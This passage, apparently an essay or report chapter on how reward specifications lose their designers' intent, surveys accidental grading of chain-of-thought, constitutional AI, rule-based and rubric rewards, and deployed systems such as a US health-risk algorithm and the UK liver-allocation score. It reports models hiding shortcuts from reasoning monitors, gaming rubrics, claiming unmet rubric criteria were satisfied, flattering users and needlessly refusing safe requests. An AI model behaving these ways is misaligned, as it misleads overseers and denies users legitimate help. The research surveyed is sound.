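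Some developers have accidentally exposed a model's reasoning to the reward function. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety organization Redwood Research, discusses an error that did this in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model. The same error had affected two earlier models, and Anthropic did not notice it for a long time. Redwood guesses that many groups were building training tasks in parallel and that nobody was responsible for checking all of them. It argues that somebody could have caught the error by reading 100 random samples of what the reward function received. If 8% of the samples were faulty, the chance of seeing none in 100 would be about one in 4,000. But an earlier error at Anthropic had affected fewer than one sample in 10,000, and the same check would have had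 at most a 1% chance of finding it.

OpenAI has also disclosed that it accidentally graded the reasoning in some training runs for released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. Its analyses found no clear sign that the reasoning had become less useful for monitoring, though it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* says this evidence removed about 80% of the concern the incident would otherwise have caused.

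OpenAI's result doesn't contradict Google's, because the effect probably depends on what the reward measures. If the reward penalizes shortcuts, a model can score higher by not mentioning the ones it takes. A reward that mostly measures something else, such as whether an answer is correct, may have little effect on what the model discloses, even if the grader can see its reasoning. OpenAI itself expects that enough pressure on what a model discloses would make its reasoning less useful for monitoring.

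### Why the tests looked good

The four cases went wrong in different ways, but in each of them at least one measurement gave no warning or even improved.

| Case | Fault in the reward | What looked good | What exposed the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | Too few needless refusals among the bad examples | The safety score | A test on safe requests after reinforcement learning |
| Sycophancy | New signals outweighed the reward that restrained flattery | The A/B test and most fixed tests | User feedback and monitoring after release |
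| Goblins | A reward for playful style also favored creature words | The usual tests, none of which fell | Users' complaints, then a comparison of training outputs |
| Shortcuts | Training put pressure on the reasoning as well as the work | The drop in hacking terms | A check of the solutions themselves |

More examples of the right kind would clearly have helped only in the refusal case. There, the labels showed the policy's preference for answering safe requests too rarely for the reward model to learn it. OpenAI's April update still included the reward that restrained flattery, so the company needed to change the balance of rewards. In the goblin case, the reward favored something that nobody is known to have requested, and someone comparing the instructions with the finished model could have confirmed that it was playful without noticing anything extra. In Google's comparable run, hiding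 the reasoning from the grader was enough to keep mentions of hacking steady.

The tests failed for different reasons too. A safety score can't detect needless refusals because it measures only half of what the policy requires, and OpenAI caught that problem quickly because it had a second test for the other half. The A/B test was less independent of the reward than it appeared because the two shared a source of information. OpenAI had no relevant test for the goblins, and it is hard to see how it could have written one in advance.

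OpenAI seems to have noticed the more conspicuous problems sooner. The refusal of every safe request was obvious after one training run, and the flattery was clear within days of release. The goblins took months and several model versions to notice, because an occasional goblin looked like a harmless joke. A model's hidden shortcuts may take even longer to detect, since anyone who monitors only its reasoning will see fewer problems over time.

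## Written rules applied by AI graders

A developer can shorten this chain by having a language model judge responses against the written rules. Su and colleagues, who expect language models to make hand-written rewards obsolete, argue that "language preserves intent." A language model asked for a reward that makes robots "collaborate efficiently," they reason, already encodes a lot of information about what efficient collaboration looks like.

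A language model could infer some intent that the request leaves out without violating the data-processing inequality, because it also draws on what it learned from human writing. For example, it might guess that router customers want a warning before a reset, even if the guideline never mentions warnings. But it can guess only what people usually want, so a support team with unusual wishes would still have to state them.

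### Constitutional AI

The best-known method of this kind is constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022. The "constitution" is a list of principles in plain English, such as an instruction to choose the less harmful of two responses. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, describe the training as follows:

1. Engineers take a model that follows all instructions, even harmful ones, and collect its responses to harmful requests.
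2. A copy of the model criticizes each response in light of one randomly chosen principle, and the original model rewrites the response. This happens several times, with a new principle each time.
3. Engineers train a new model to imitate the rewritten responses, along with ordinary helpful ones.
4. The new model writes pairs of responses, and an AI grader decides which response in each pair better follows a randomly chosen principle.
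5. Those decisions then replace contractors' choices in reinforcement learning.

People write the principles, but models interpret them in the second and fourth steps. "Harm" might mean only physical injury, or it might include hurt feelings and damaged reputations. He and colleagues warn that a model may switch between these readings unpredictably. Mu and colleagues also thought that such general principles left the model too much discretion for a company that needs to enforce detailed rules about what to refuse and how. Their rule-based rewards have the grader answer much narrower questions.

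### Rule-based rewards

The researchers first break the behavior policy into propositions, which are true-or-false statements about a response, such as "it contains a short apology" or "it criticizes the user's morals." Rules then rank combinations of these propositions in the same order as the scoring instructions for human annotators.

An AI grader receives a separate prompt for each proposition, with a description of the policy and some examples, and answers yes or no. The method uses the probability that the grader assigns to "yes", so a doubtful case can get 0.6. It also combines these probabilities into five broader ones, such as the probability that the response is ideal. Each response ends up with about 20 numbers, $\phi_1$ to $\phi_N$, and its total reward is

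$$R_{\text{tot}} = R_{\text{rm}} + \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\phi_i$$

$R_{\text{rm}}$ is the score from an ordinary reward model that learned only from comparisons of helpfulness. The weights $w_i$ determine how much each proposition adds or subtracts. To fit them, a language model writes four responses to each prompt, one ideal, two flawed and one unacceptable. For every pair in which response $a$ should rank above response $b$, a program calculates

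$$\max\left(0,\ 1 + R_{\text{tot}}(b) - R_{\text{tot}}(a)\right)$$

and it adjusts the weights to make the average as small as possible. A pair adds nothing once the better response leads by at least one point.

In an invented example, the helpfulness model scores a polite refusal at 2.0 points and a judgmental one at 2.3. The grader assigns a probability of 0.05 to the proposition that the first contains judgmental language, and 0.95 for the second. If $w$ is the weight on this proposition, the polite refusal leads by $-0.3 - 0.9w$ points, so $w$ must be about −1.44 or lower for it to lead by at least one point. If a weaker grader assigned both refusals a probability of 0.5, no value of $w$ could change the judgmental refusal's 0.3-point lead.

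This reward applies the rules to every response the chatbot produces in training, so every needless refusal loses points. The shortage of bad refusals that spoiled OpenAI's human-labeled data therefore no longer matters.

People still have to interpret the policy. The researchers labeled 518 responses by hand and revised the grader's prompts until its answers matched their labels well enough, so they effectively decided what counted as "judgmental". An automated process also decided which type of response each request called for. Of the requests it marked as safe to answer, only 85% had the same human label. If the humans were right about the other 15%, the grader was applying the wrong rules to those requests, even if it applied them accurately.

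### Better balance, but not the safest chatbot

Mu and colleagues compared three chatbots that differed in their safety training. In the main human evaluation, members of the research team judged the responses without knowing which chatbot produced them.

| Safety training | Responses without unsafe content | Safe requests not refused | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, only helpfulness data | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
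| Human labels | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two percentages, so it is high only if both are high. The chatbot trained with rule-based rewards scored 5.4 points higher than the one trained with human labels because it refused far fewer safe requests. But the chatbot with no safety training also outscored the one trained with human labels, and it scored 1.3 points lower than the rule-based one, a difference within the margin of error.

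On a harder test of 790 unsafe requests from real conversations, the chatbot without safety training produced unsafe content about 31% of the time according to the researchers' grader, compared with 4% for rule-based rewards and 0.2% for human labels. Two other automated tools ranked the chatbots in the same order. Rule-based rewards improved safety, but human labels improved it more, though they also caused more needless refusals. A policy team that cared much more about unsafe content than about refusals might prefer the chatbot trained on human labels, despite its lower F1.

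The method also needs a capable grader. Average accuracy on the hand-labeled propositions was 44% for the smallest of four graders, 68% and 75% for the next two, and 94% for the largest, which was about the size of GPT-4. In a separate experiment, chatbots trained on the same written policy refused more safe requests when the grader was smaller.

Mu and colleagues acknowledge that their method suits behavior that people can split into explicit, easily judged statements. The qualities of a good essay are harder to split this way. They suggest using rules for simple requirements, such as avoiding slang, and relying on human preferences to judge qualities such as coherence. The router team's request for "clear" answers would probably need both.

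### A constitution from the public

In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked whether members of the public could write the principles. They recruited 1,002 American adults, who proposed 1,127 statements about how a chatbot should behave and cast 38,252 votes on them. The researchers turned these into a constitution in four steps, each of which changed what the participants had asked for.

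Moderators first removed duplicate, nonsensical, hateful, and irrelevant statements, which left 275. They counted "The AI should report illegal activity" as irrelevant because the chatbot had no way to report it. That is a reasonable technical judgment, but it means the constitution does not reflect the wish at all.

The researchers then selected statements by consensus. Software had sorted the voters into two groups with different opinions, and each statement's score was the share of one group that agreed multiplied by the share of the other. A statement with 90% support in one group and 80% in the other would score 0.72 and just miss the cutoff of 0.723. The researchers chose that cutoff to include 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's existing constitution, so that the training method would be more likely to work without changes.

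Next, they merged similar statements, because training picks principles at random and repeating an idea gives it more influence. Anthropic's own constitution uses the word "harmless" six times. Finally, they reworded the statements as instructions for comparing two responses. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful." The grader must now choose one response even if both are rude, whereas both could have failed the original standard.

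Huang and colleagues acknowledge that selecting, merging and rewording the statements all threaten the validity of the result. To limit their own influence, they changed the wording as little as possible and had two or three people do much of the work independently.

They then trained two otherwise identical models, one on the public's constitution and one on Anthropic's. The public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test and did about as well at math and language. Its constitution put more emphasis on objectivity, which seems to have affected how it answered questions. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence, while the other model refused to answer. But it appeared to decline political opinion questions more often. The researchers consider both behaviors consistent with objectivity. Some participants may have wanted balanced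 answers about politics rather than none, but the researchers didn't ask them about the finished model.

The researchers had no direct measure of whether the model followed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had investigated how closely a model trained this way follows any specific principle. The study also left the model to resolve conflicts between principles. Participants had proposed both that AI should accept people of all races and religions and that it should not be trained on the principles of diversity, equity and inclusion. The selection process filtered out such conflicts, but He and colleagues point out that being as helpful as possible to the user still conflicts with several safety principles.

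### Disagreement about what a rule means

He et al. give an example of how a model can apply a seemingly clear rule. They told GPT-4 that it was operating an elevator under Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to let a human come to harm. When a couple who apparently hadn't heard about a virus lockdown wanted to go to the lobby, GPT-4 locked them in the elevator for their own safety.

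To measure how common such differences of interpretation are, the researchers adapted 56 rules from Anthropic's earlier constitution and asked five openly available models whether responses in real conversations complied with them. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations tested. The rate of disagreement exceeded 85% for two rules, one about a right to equal treatment and the other about desiring only humanity's benefit.

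They then studied the five most disputed rules on 5,000 conversations. They measured disagreement by entropy, which is zero when all the graders agree, 0.72 bits when they split four to one, and one bit when they split evenly. The researchers also tried telling all five models to use the same method courts use to read statutes, such as reading the rule narrowly or following its broader purpose. Disagreement was usually highest, or close to it, when the models received no such instruction. Which instructions reduced disagreement depended on the rule, and only a few did so for the rule about humanity's benefit.

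Rewriting the rules had a larger effect. In this experiment, a single model played 12 interpreters, each with a different way of reading, and another model revised five rules to reduce disagreement. The table shows three of the rules, with the average entropy on the 5,000 conversations.

| Original rule | Entropy | Revised rule | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | 0.265 | Do not promote or condone them | 0.027 |
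| Respect everyone's privacy, reputation and property rights | 0.345 | Do not infringe on them | 0.096 |
| Minimize long-term risks for humanity | 0.337 | Prioritize actions that reduce those risks | 0.016 |

If one of the 12 interpreters dissented in every conversation, the average would be 0.41, so the original rules caused moderate disagreement and the revised ones hardly any.

The first revision suggests how this can happen. A soup recipe does nothing to oppose torture, so a strict reader would say that it breaks the original rule and a lenient reader would say that the rule doesn't apply. Both would agree that it doesn't promote torture. But the new rule is also weaker, because a neutral account of slavery complies with it, whereas whoever wrote the original may have wanted the chatbot to condemn slavery. Most of the seven people who compared the versions saw no substantial change in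 meaning. He et al. caution that consistent interpretation doesn't guarantee agreement with the rulemaker's intent.

### Stress tests of a published policy

Detailed policies leave room for interpretation too. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) had language models write more than 300,000 requests that force a choice between two values, such as following instructions and being honest. Twelve models from four companies answered them, and their answers diverged substantially on more than 70,000.

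The researchers then checked five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published policy, using three AI graders that each received the full text. A majority of the graders faulted all five models on 0.7% of the requests where the models gave similar answers, and on 9.7% of those where the answers differed most. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign of problems in the policy, because if five very different answers all break the rules, there may be no answer that complies. In one case, they found that helping the user went against a safety rule and refusing went against the instruction to assume good intentions.

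But these figures depend heavily on who does the grading. The 9.7% becomes 49.4% if one grader's objection is enough to fault an answer. Across 5,000 responses, one grader objected to 48% and the other two to about 36%. The graders agreed with each other more (Fleiss' kappa of 0.42) than the hate-speech annotators who had only a short definition, but less than those with detailed guidelines. This comparison is only rough, because the requests here were designed to be difficult.

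Most disagreements between the graders were about what the policy meant, and they rarely arose because one grader had overlooked something. In one case, a parent asked for a science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model wrote one. OpenAI's o3 approved the response because nothing in the curriculum was false. Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet judged it inaccurate because it left out established theories. The policy called for accuracy but apparently didn't specify whether an omission at the user's request counts as an inaccuracy. Training a model with either grader would have settled the question without anyone at OpenAI deciding it.

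A policy can also be too coarse. When a user in danger asked how to build weapons for self-defense, all five models refused to explain how to make a gun from household items. Only some suggested other ways to stay safe, but the graders passed all five. A reward based only on compliance would give a model no reason to prefer the more useful refusal.

These scenarios were built around conflicts, so the results don't show how often the policy fails in ordinary use. Disagreement among OpenAI's models could also come from differences in their size and training. The disagreement among graders is harder to dismiss, because all three judged the same response using the same text.

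### Rubrics written by experts and by models

Developers can reduce this discretion by writing a separate rubric for every request. HealthBench, a medical test from OpenAI, does this with criteria written by doctors. An answer about chest pain, for instance, might earn points for telling the user to call an ambulance. Such rubrics are expensive, so developers increasingly have language models write them.

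Rubrics written by people and by models can reward different things. *RubricRAG* (2026) found that rubrics written by models without examples captured some of the general intent of HealthBench's rubrics but missed their detailed clinical criteria. *Rubric Spans are Label Representations* (2026) describes a set of student answers that teachers' rubrics scored on the number and variety of scientific questions each student asked, while model-written rubrics scored depth of understanding and particular biological concepts. The exercise was apparently about asking questions, but the model wasn't given that information and used criteria that seem sensible for grading biology in general.

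Better methods of generating rubrics narrow the gap. In *Rubricon*, Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026) have a model draft several rubrics, keep the one that best separates good responses from bad, and then add and remove criteria after testing it on sample responses. Scores from the resulting rubrics matched those from expert rubrics 9% better than those from the best competing automatic method did, and a small model trained with the new rubrics did 4.5% better on HealthBench than one trained with a rival method's rubrics. Testing a rubric on real responses can show that a criterion is too easy, but it is less likely to reveal a teaching goal that nobody wrote down.

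A good rubric can still fail in training. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical and science questions, using either a weak or a strong grader to apply the rubrics. Every 25 training steps, they took the criteria that a model had just started to get credit for and asked three leading models whether the trained model deserved it. With the weak grader, the share of these criteria for which all three said no rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

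The two graders made the same kinds of mistakes in similar proportions. Over a third involved answers that met only part of a criterion, as when a rubric requires a drug's dose and main side effect and the answer gives only the dose. In about a third, the grader gave credit for something the answer never stated. In the rest, it accepted something merely related to what the rubric required.

*OPD Before RL* (2026) reports that as training went on, a model increasingly wrote that its answers satisfied the rubric, even when the requested derivation or explanation was missing.

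Even with the strong grader, training made the model's answers more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. When Mahmoud and colleagues gave leading models the rubrics, those models preferred the answers from after training, but without the rubrics they preferred the answers from before it.

The rubrics in this experiment probably encouraged this, because every criterion had a positive weight. The reward was the weighted share of criteria that the answer met, so nothing directly reduced the score for a false or irrelevant statement. If a rubric has ten equal criteria, a careful answer that meets seven gets 0.7, while one that meets nine and adds a dangerous error gets 0.9, even though a doctor reading it would surely notice the error. Mahmoud and colleagues call their evidence for this explanation correlational, and the judges without rubrics were language models with their own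 biases.

### Weights that contradict the text

A constitution usually describes what matters without giving exact weights. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behavior that Anthropic intends for its Claude models, and Anthropic uses it in training. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) turned that text into a reward with explicit weights and found that one of the weights contradicted the text.

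The researchers first had Claude Opus 4.7 break the constitution into 329 rubric items, each with a scoring scale and the passage it came from, and refined the list over several rounds. Three smaller models, Gemma, Qwen and GPT-OSS, then each scored a set of responses on 89 of the items and ranked the same responses with guidance from the constitution. A program found the item weights that best reproduced each model's rankings.

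The constitution discourages sycophancy, so the weight on sycophancy should be negative. It was negative for GPT-OSS, but close to zero for Qwen and positive for Gemma. A reward based on Gemma's rankings would therefore have encouraged flattery, even though Gemma had been told to follow the constitution. This is the clearest evidence here against the claim that language preserves intent. The text made it clear enough that Claude shouldn't flatter people, so the intent was lost in Gemma's rankings.

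*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that constitutional AI is more transparent than RLHF because the public can read and debate the principles, whereas crowdworkers' choices are opaque. That is an advantage, but someone who read only the constitution would not have learned how much weight Gemma gave to sycophancy. Gaebler and colleagues could see this weight because their method gave sycophancy a separate number. After they changed it, the models they trained were much less swayed by whether users said they liked a text.

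The researchers altered some of the preference data to favor job recommendations that fit gender stereotypes. Models trained with ordinary reward models picked up the bias. Those trained with the rubric mostly did not, because one of its items measured whether a model treated men and women differently, but not which of them benefited. Losing information in translation can therefore help when nobody wants the model to learn it.

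Someone still has to choose the weights. When Gaebler and colleagues increased the weight on helpfulness, the models became both more helpful and more harmful, and the constitution doesn't specify exactly how much weight helpfulness should get. The rubric also doesn't directly control behavior it omits. The researchers trained models to imitate the highest-scoring responses from a fixed set, so it is unclear how well their reward would work under reinforcement learning, where a model can learn to exploit flaws in the reward.

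### Working backward from the reward

If a reward has no readable weights, researchers can try to infer what it favors. *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin, 2026) describes a method that starts with copies of a model saved at different points in training. A language model looks at how the copies' responses change and suggests objectives that might explain the rewards, such as "be more specific". The method keeps the suggestion that explains the most, looks for responses whose rewards are still unexplained, and repeats the process.

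To check the results, the researchers trained new models on the recovered objectives alone. These models reached more than 90% of the reward that the original training achieved. So a short list in plain English could replace most of what the reward model favored, at least as measured by the reward model's own scores.

The remainder can matter a great deal. One reward model in the study was supposed to promote helpfulness. In a typical run, the method showed that the model rewarded specific, clear advice (a weight of 0.35) and longer responses (0.27), but also greater permissiveness about illegal or unethical acts (0.08). A policy team would probably want to hear about the permissiveness first, even though it had the smallest weight of the three.

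The method found a misaligned objective of this kind in 59% of 34 runs, so a developer who ran it once would have a good chance of missing the problem. Checking a prepared list of 15 objectives found one in 44% of runs, and showing a language model a sample of responses and asking it for objectives never found one. People also had trouble recognizing the objectives. When they saw examples and had to choose the matching objective from four options, they were right 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

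### Training on the text itself

Some developers now skip the grader and train a model directly on documents about its constitution, much as it learned from other text. Anthropic reports that such documents, together with fictional stories about AIs that behave well, improved Claude's behavior in tests that looked nothing like the training material. Demonstrations of the desired behavior were often not enough. Teaching the model to explain why some actions are better than others was more effective. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) cites similar findings that a model generalizes better when its training links behavior to the underlying values.

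Lowet and Kurzeja (2026), in *Constitutional adapters*, used the same idea to make small add-ons for existing models. They trained the add-ons on machine-written documents that contained no harmful requests, yet the add-ons made models better at resisting attempts to get around their safeguards. Increasing an add-on's strength made the model more resistant but less likely to answer harmless requests.

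This is the best support for Su and colleagues' view. A model that has learned the reasons for a rule may be able to handle cases the rule's authors never thought of, which a list of yes/no propositions can't do. But the reported gains are in broad measures of good behavior, and a model could improve on those while misreading a particular provision.

According to *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, developers commonly break a specification into a list of facts or values and then generate many documents that each reinforce a few of them. Whoever makes the list decides which parts of the specification the model will read about most, and a provision left off the list may get no documents at all.

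## Deployed systems that met their specification and missed its purpose

Developers find out after one training run if a chatbot refuses every safe request, but the organizations behind the next three systems had no such warning. Their software worked as specified for years on hospital patients, people waiting for a liver, and Facebook users, while each objective left out something the organization had said it wanted.

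Most organizations have several aims, and an objective that neglects the announced one may serve another very well. An outsider who discovers such a gap may still assume that somebody mistranslated the announced aim. Suppose the router company's support team wants customers to get warnings, while its finance department wants shorter chats. A guideline that favors short answers could be a bad translation of the support team's aim or a good translation of the finance department's, and the chatbot would be the same either way.

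Whether intent was lost or gave way to a competing aim depends on what the people responsible for the system's purpose knew when they approved or kept the objective. If they didn't know it would favor answers without warnings, and would have objected, their intent was lost. If they knew and kept it because short chats save money, the company had competing aims and the objective served one of them. A document from before the launch that compares the chosen objective with an alternative, and names whoever made the choice, would usually settle the question, but such documents are rarely public. The next best evidence is how the organization responded once it learned of the result, although it may have fixed the problem only to avoid bad publicity, or left it alone because the repair was expensive. A competing aim is also a weaker explanation if an equally convenient objective would have served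 it better.

### Medical cost in place of medical need

American health systems run care-management programs that give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. These programs are expensive, so hospitals use commercial software to find the patients who would benefit most. By industry estimates, such software scores about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used products. Its stated goal was to predict complex health needs.

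Two substitutions separated the program's purpose from the model's target. Measuring how much each patient would benefit would mean estimating how they would do with and without the program, which is difficult, so health systems assumed that the patients with the greatest needs would benefit most. The developer then used a patient's total medical costs in the coming year to represent need. The model predicted those costs from the previous year's insurance claims, without using race.

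The model predicted costs well. Obermeyer and colleagues had the scores and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, later costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. The two groups' costs were about as close at other score levels, so anyone who tested the model only against its own target would have found little sign of bias.

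The researchers found that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same scores. The hospital automatically put patients forward for the program if they scored above the 97th percentile. At that score, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anemia at the same scores.

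The model underestimated Black patients' needs because the health system spent less on them. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients. They had fewer operations and specialist visits but more emergency visits and dialysis. Everyone in the study had insurance, so a lack of coverage can't explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that discrimination by doctors may contribute, along with barriers such as transport, childcare and patients' distrust of doctors. A model that learns to predict spending will underestimate the needs of people who received too little care.

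The study's best-known finding is that removing this disparity would raise the Black share of patients automatically selected for the program from 17.7% to 46.5%. The second figure comes from a simulation in which the researchers replaced healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally sick. They judged sickness using hospital records from the year the score was supposed to predict, which no model could have had in advance. The 46.5% therefore shows how far the selection was from treating equally sick patients equally, and a better model would not necessarily reach it.

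Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the same hospital's data to see what a different target could achieve. The table describes the patients each model put in its top 3%.

| Target | Black share of those selected | Share of all patients' costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% |
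| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% |

Changing the target from costs to illness nearly doubled the share of Black patients. The other columns changed much less, so a developer comparing the models on general accuracy would have had little reason to prefer one target over another.

Doctors could have corrected the scores, because the hospital also asked them to consider every patient above the 55th percentile. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing randomly among patients with similar scores would have made that share 18.3%, a difference the researchers' test could not distinguish from chance. Choosing the patients predicted to have the most chronic conditions at each score level would have made it 26.9%.

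The problem went unnoticed until outside researchers with unusual access to the model's inputs, target and results found it. After finishing their analysis, they contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the work on 3.7 million patients from its national data. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then tried a target that combined health with cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. When the study came out, they were still working to include such improvements in a future version.

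Predicting total costs was not the best choice for either of the program's aims, improving care or saving money. Obermeyer and colleagues call the choice of cost reasonable because the program was partly meant to save money, and a hospital that cared mainly about savings might have been content with the scores. But care management saves money mostly by preventing emergencies and hospital stays, and it increases spending on primary care and help at home. In their results, the model trained on avoidable costs found more of the costs that the program could prevent than the model trained on total costs did, and it also selected more Black patients.

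The choice to predict costs was probably due largely to convention. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated the ten most widely used algorithms, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted costs. That gave developers who wanted to do well in the comparison a good reason to predict costs, whatever hospitals needed. The manufacturer's cooperation also suggests that it hadn't knowingly sacrificed sick patients' care to save money, though by then it knew what the researchers had found.

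The hospitals and insurers that bought the software, however, may have had different priorities from the manufacturer. For Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, a reporter contacted eight large health insurers, two major hospitals and the Society of Actuaries, all of which declined to comment. The manufacturer's notes on choosing the target and its correspondence with early customers could show what those customers wanted. If they asked for savings after seeing which patients a health-based target would select, they had competing aims. If nobody compared the patients selected by cost-based and health-based targets before 2019, the intent was lost, and cost became the target because the industry was used to predicting it.

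### A liver score with a five-year limit

In 2018, NHS Blood and Transplant, which manages organ donation in the UK, introduced a national system for offering livers to adults on the waiting list. Before that, it offered livers to transplant centers by region, and each center chose patients by need. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* lists two expected results: more years of life gained from donated livers and fewer deaths on the waiting list. The scheme covers livers from donors who died of brain injury, about half of the total.

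Its designers debated the aim in unusually explicit terms. According to the British Liver Trust, a charity that helped collect patients' views for a later review, the NHS considered giving each liver to the sickest patient (need), the patient likely to live longest afterward (utility), or the patient who would gain the most extra life from it (benefit). It chose benefit as a compromise between the other two. *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate*, a review of the field, describes a simulation in which benefit performed best of the options because it reduced deaths on the waiting list and gained the most years of life across the population.

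The Transplant Benefit Score puts this choice into numbers. It uses 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor, as *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?* explains. One statistical model predicts survival on the waiting list and another predicts survival after a transplant. These are regression formulas, a much older technique than language models, and nobody trains a chatbot or any other agent to raise the score. The score can be written as

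$$\text{Score} = \int_0^5 \left[S_T(t) - S_W(t)\right]dt$$

$S_T(t)$ is the predicted chance that the patient will be alive $t$ years from now with the transplant, and $S_W(t)$ is the chance without it. The integral of the difference gives the extra time the patient can expect to live over the next five years, so it doesn't count any life gained after that.

Suppose a 30-year-old would live three years without a liver transplant and 35 with one, while a 65-year-old would live six months without one and ten years with one. The younger patient would gain 32 years and the older one nine and a half. But in the first five years, the younger patient can gain only two years and the older one four and a half, so the older patient gets the liver.

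The real score behaves much the same way. Researchers applied it to data from Scotland's transplant unit, supplemented with synthetic data. By the usual measures, patients aged 60 or over were no sicker than those aged 25 to 49.

| Median prediction | Aged 25–49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Survival without a transplant | 861 days | 263 days |
| Survival with a transplant, up to five years | 1,573 days | 1,599 days |
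| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

Because the score counted only the first five years, a younger patient expected to live 861 days without a transplant could gain at most 965 days from one, even if the new liver lasted for decades. Predicted survival after a transplant is nearly the same for younger and older patients, so it hardly affects who comes first. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues conclude in *Does the UK’s liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that the score mostly measures how long people would survive without a transplant. The NHS had chosen to rank patients by benefit rather than need, but the five-year limit made the score largely a measure of need.

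The scheme did well on one of its two aims. Allen, Taylor and colleagues report in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* that deaths on the waiting list fell in the first two years and that survival after transplants did not worsen. They conclude that the scheme, which they helped develop, met its objectives. The UK switched from regional to national offering at the same time, so the score may not explain all of the improvement.

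Some of the harm fell on younger patients. BBC News' *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants* reports that they were waiting 156 days longer on average than patients over 60. NHS Blood and Transplant replied that it had to make difficult decisions and that the system was saving lives. That reply addresses deaths on the waiting list, but not whether the transplants were adding as many years of life as they could.

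Narayanan and colleagues quote comments from 2015, three years before the launch, in which a patient group warned that a five-year cap would underestimate what younger patients stood to gain. The developers said they chose the cap because they had five years of follow-up data readily available and lacked longer records. Predicting survival over 20 or 30 years would have relied on much weaker evidence, so a short horizon was defensible, but the resulting number still doesn't measure lifetime benefit.

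Most patients could not have found the problem themselves. Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis whose case the *Financial Times* investigated in 2023, learned of the score by accident. When she asked the health service to explain it, staff repeatedly told her she wouldn't understand. An independent surgeon's web calculator eventually let people see how age affected the score. The liver specialist Palak Trivedi told the newspaper that no patient under 45 could score high enough for priority, however ill. The Scottish analysis supports a weaker claim, that many younger patients had to become urgently ill before they could expect an offer, while some older patients could expect one before they were sick enough to qualify for the list.

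NHS Blood and Transplant changed the score, at first for other reasons. The waiting-list models had predicted that a patient with liver cancer would live longer than an otherwise identical patient without it, probably because the two groups' data came from different sources. For about three years, patients with liver cancer rarely received livers through the score. NHS Blood and Transplant updated the estimates in October 2022, and in May 2023 it stopped counting whether a patient was in the hospital, but it kept the five-year limit.

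A formal review followed. In PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), seven patient organizations asked the reviewers to consider years of life beyond the cap and to include quality of life on the waiting list in the score. One patient waited more than three years and was too ill to work by the second. Patients objected that the score left out such suffering, but the scheme's stated aim had never included measuring it.

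Besides lifting the cap, the review's draft recommendations included a needs-based score with measures of quality of life, an appeals process, and an end to using age without adjustment, according to PSC Support's *NLOS*, the charity's reply that September. The charity complained that the NHS had left some agreed changes unimplemented for more than five years. In December, Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead its implementation. Rowe had co-written the study of how the score treats different ages.

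If the NHS adopts a needs-based score, it will have moved its aim closer to what the old score measured. The finished scheme may then match its stated purpose much better, even though no one has fixed the original measure of benefit.

The case for lost intent is that the scheme defined benefit as extra life, and that the developers added the cap because they lacked data, not because they wanted to favor older patients. Narayanan and colleagues add that even in 2024 the developers discussed the cap as a limitation without mentioning its effect on the young. Competing aims are also a plausible explanation, because the scheme was supposed to reduce deaths on the list and the score is good at that. The longer waits don't show which explanation is right, since the patient organizations themselves accept that the scheme was never meant to equalize waiting times.

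Whatever NHS Blood and Transplant wrote in response to the patient group's 2015 warning would settle whether the intent was lost. Its advisers may have compared a longer horizon with the five-year one and decided that preventing deaths on the list mattered more, which would be a choice between two aims. But if they set the comment aside and kept the cap because the data were convenient, they lost the intent even though the group had explained exactly how that would happen.

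### Counting meaningful interactions

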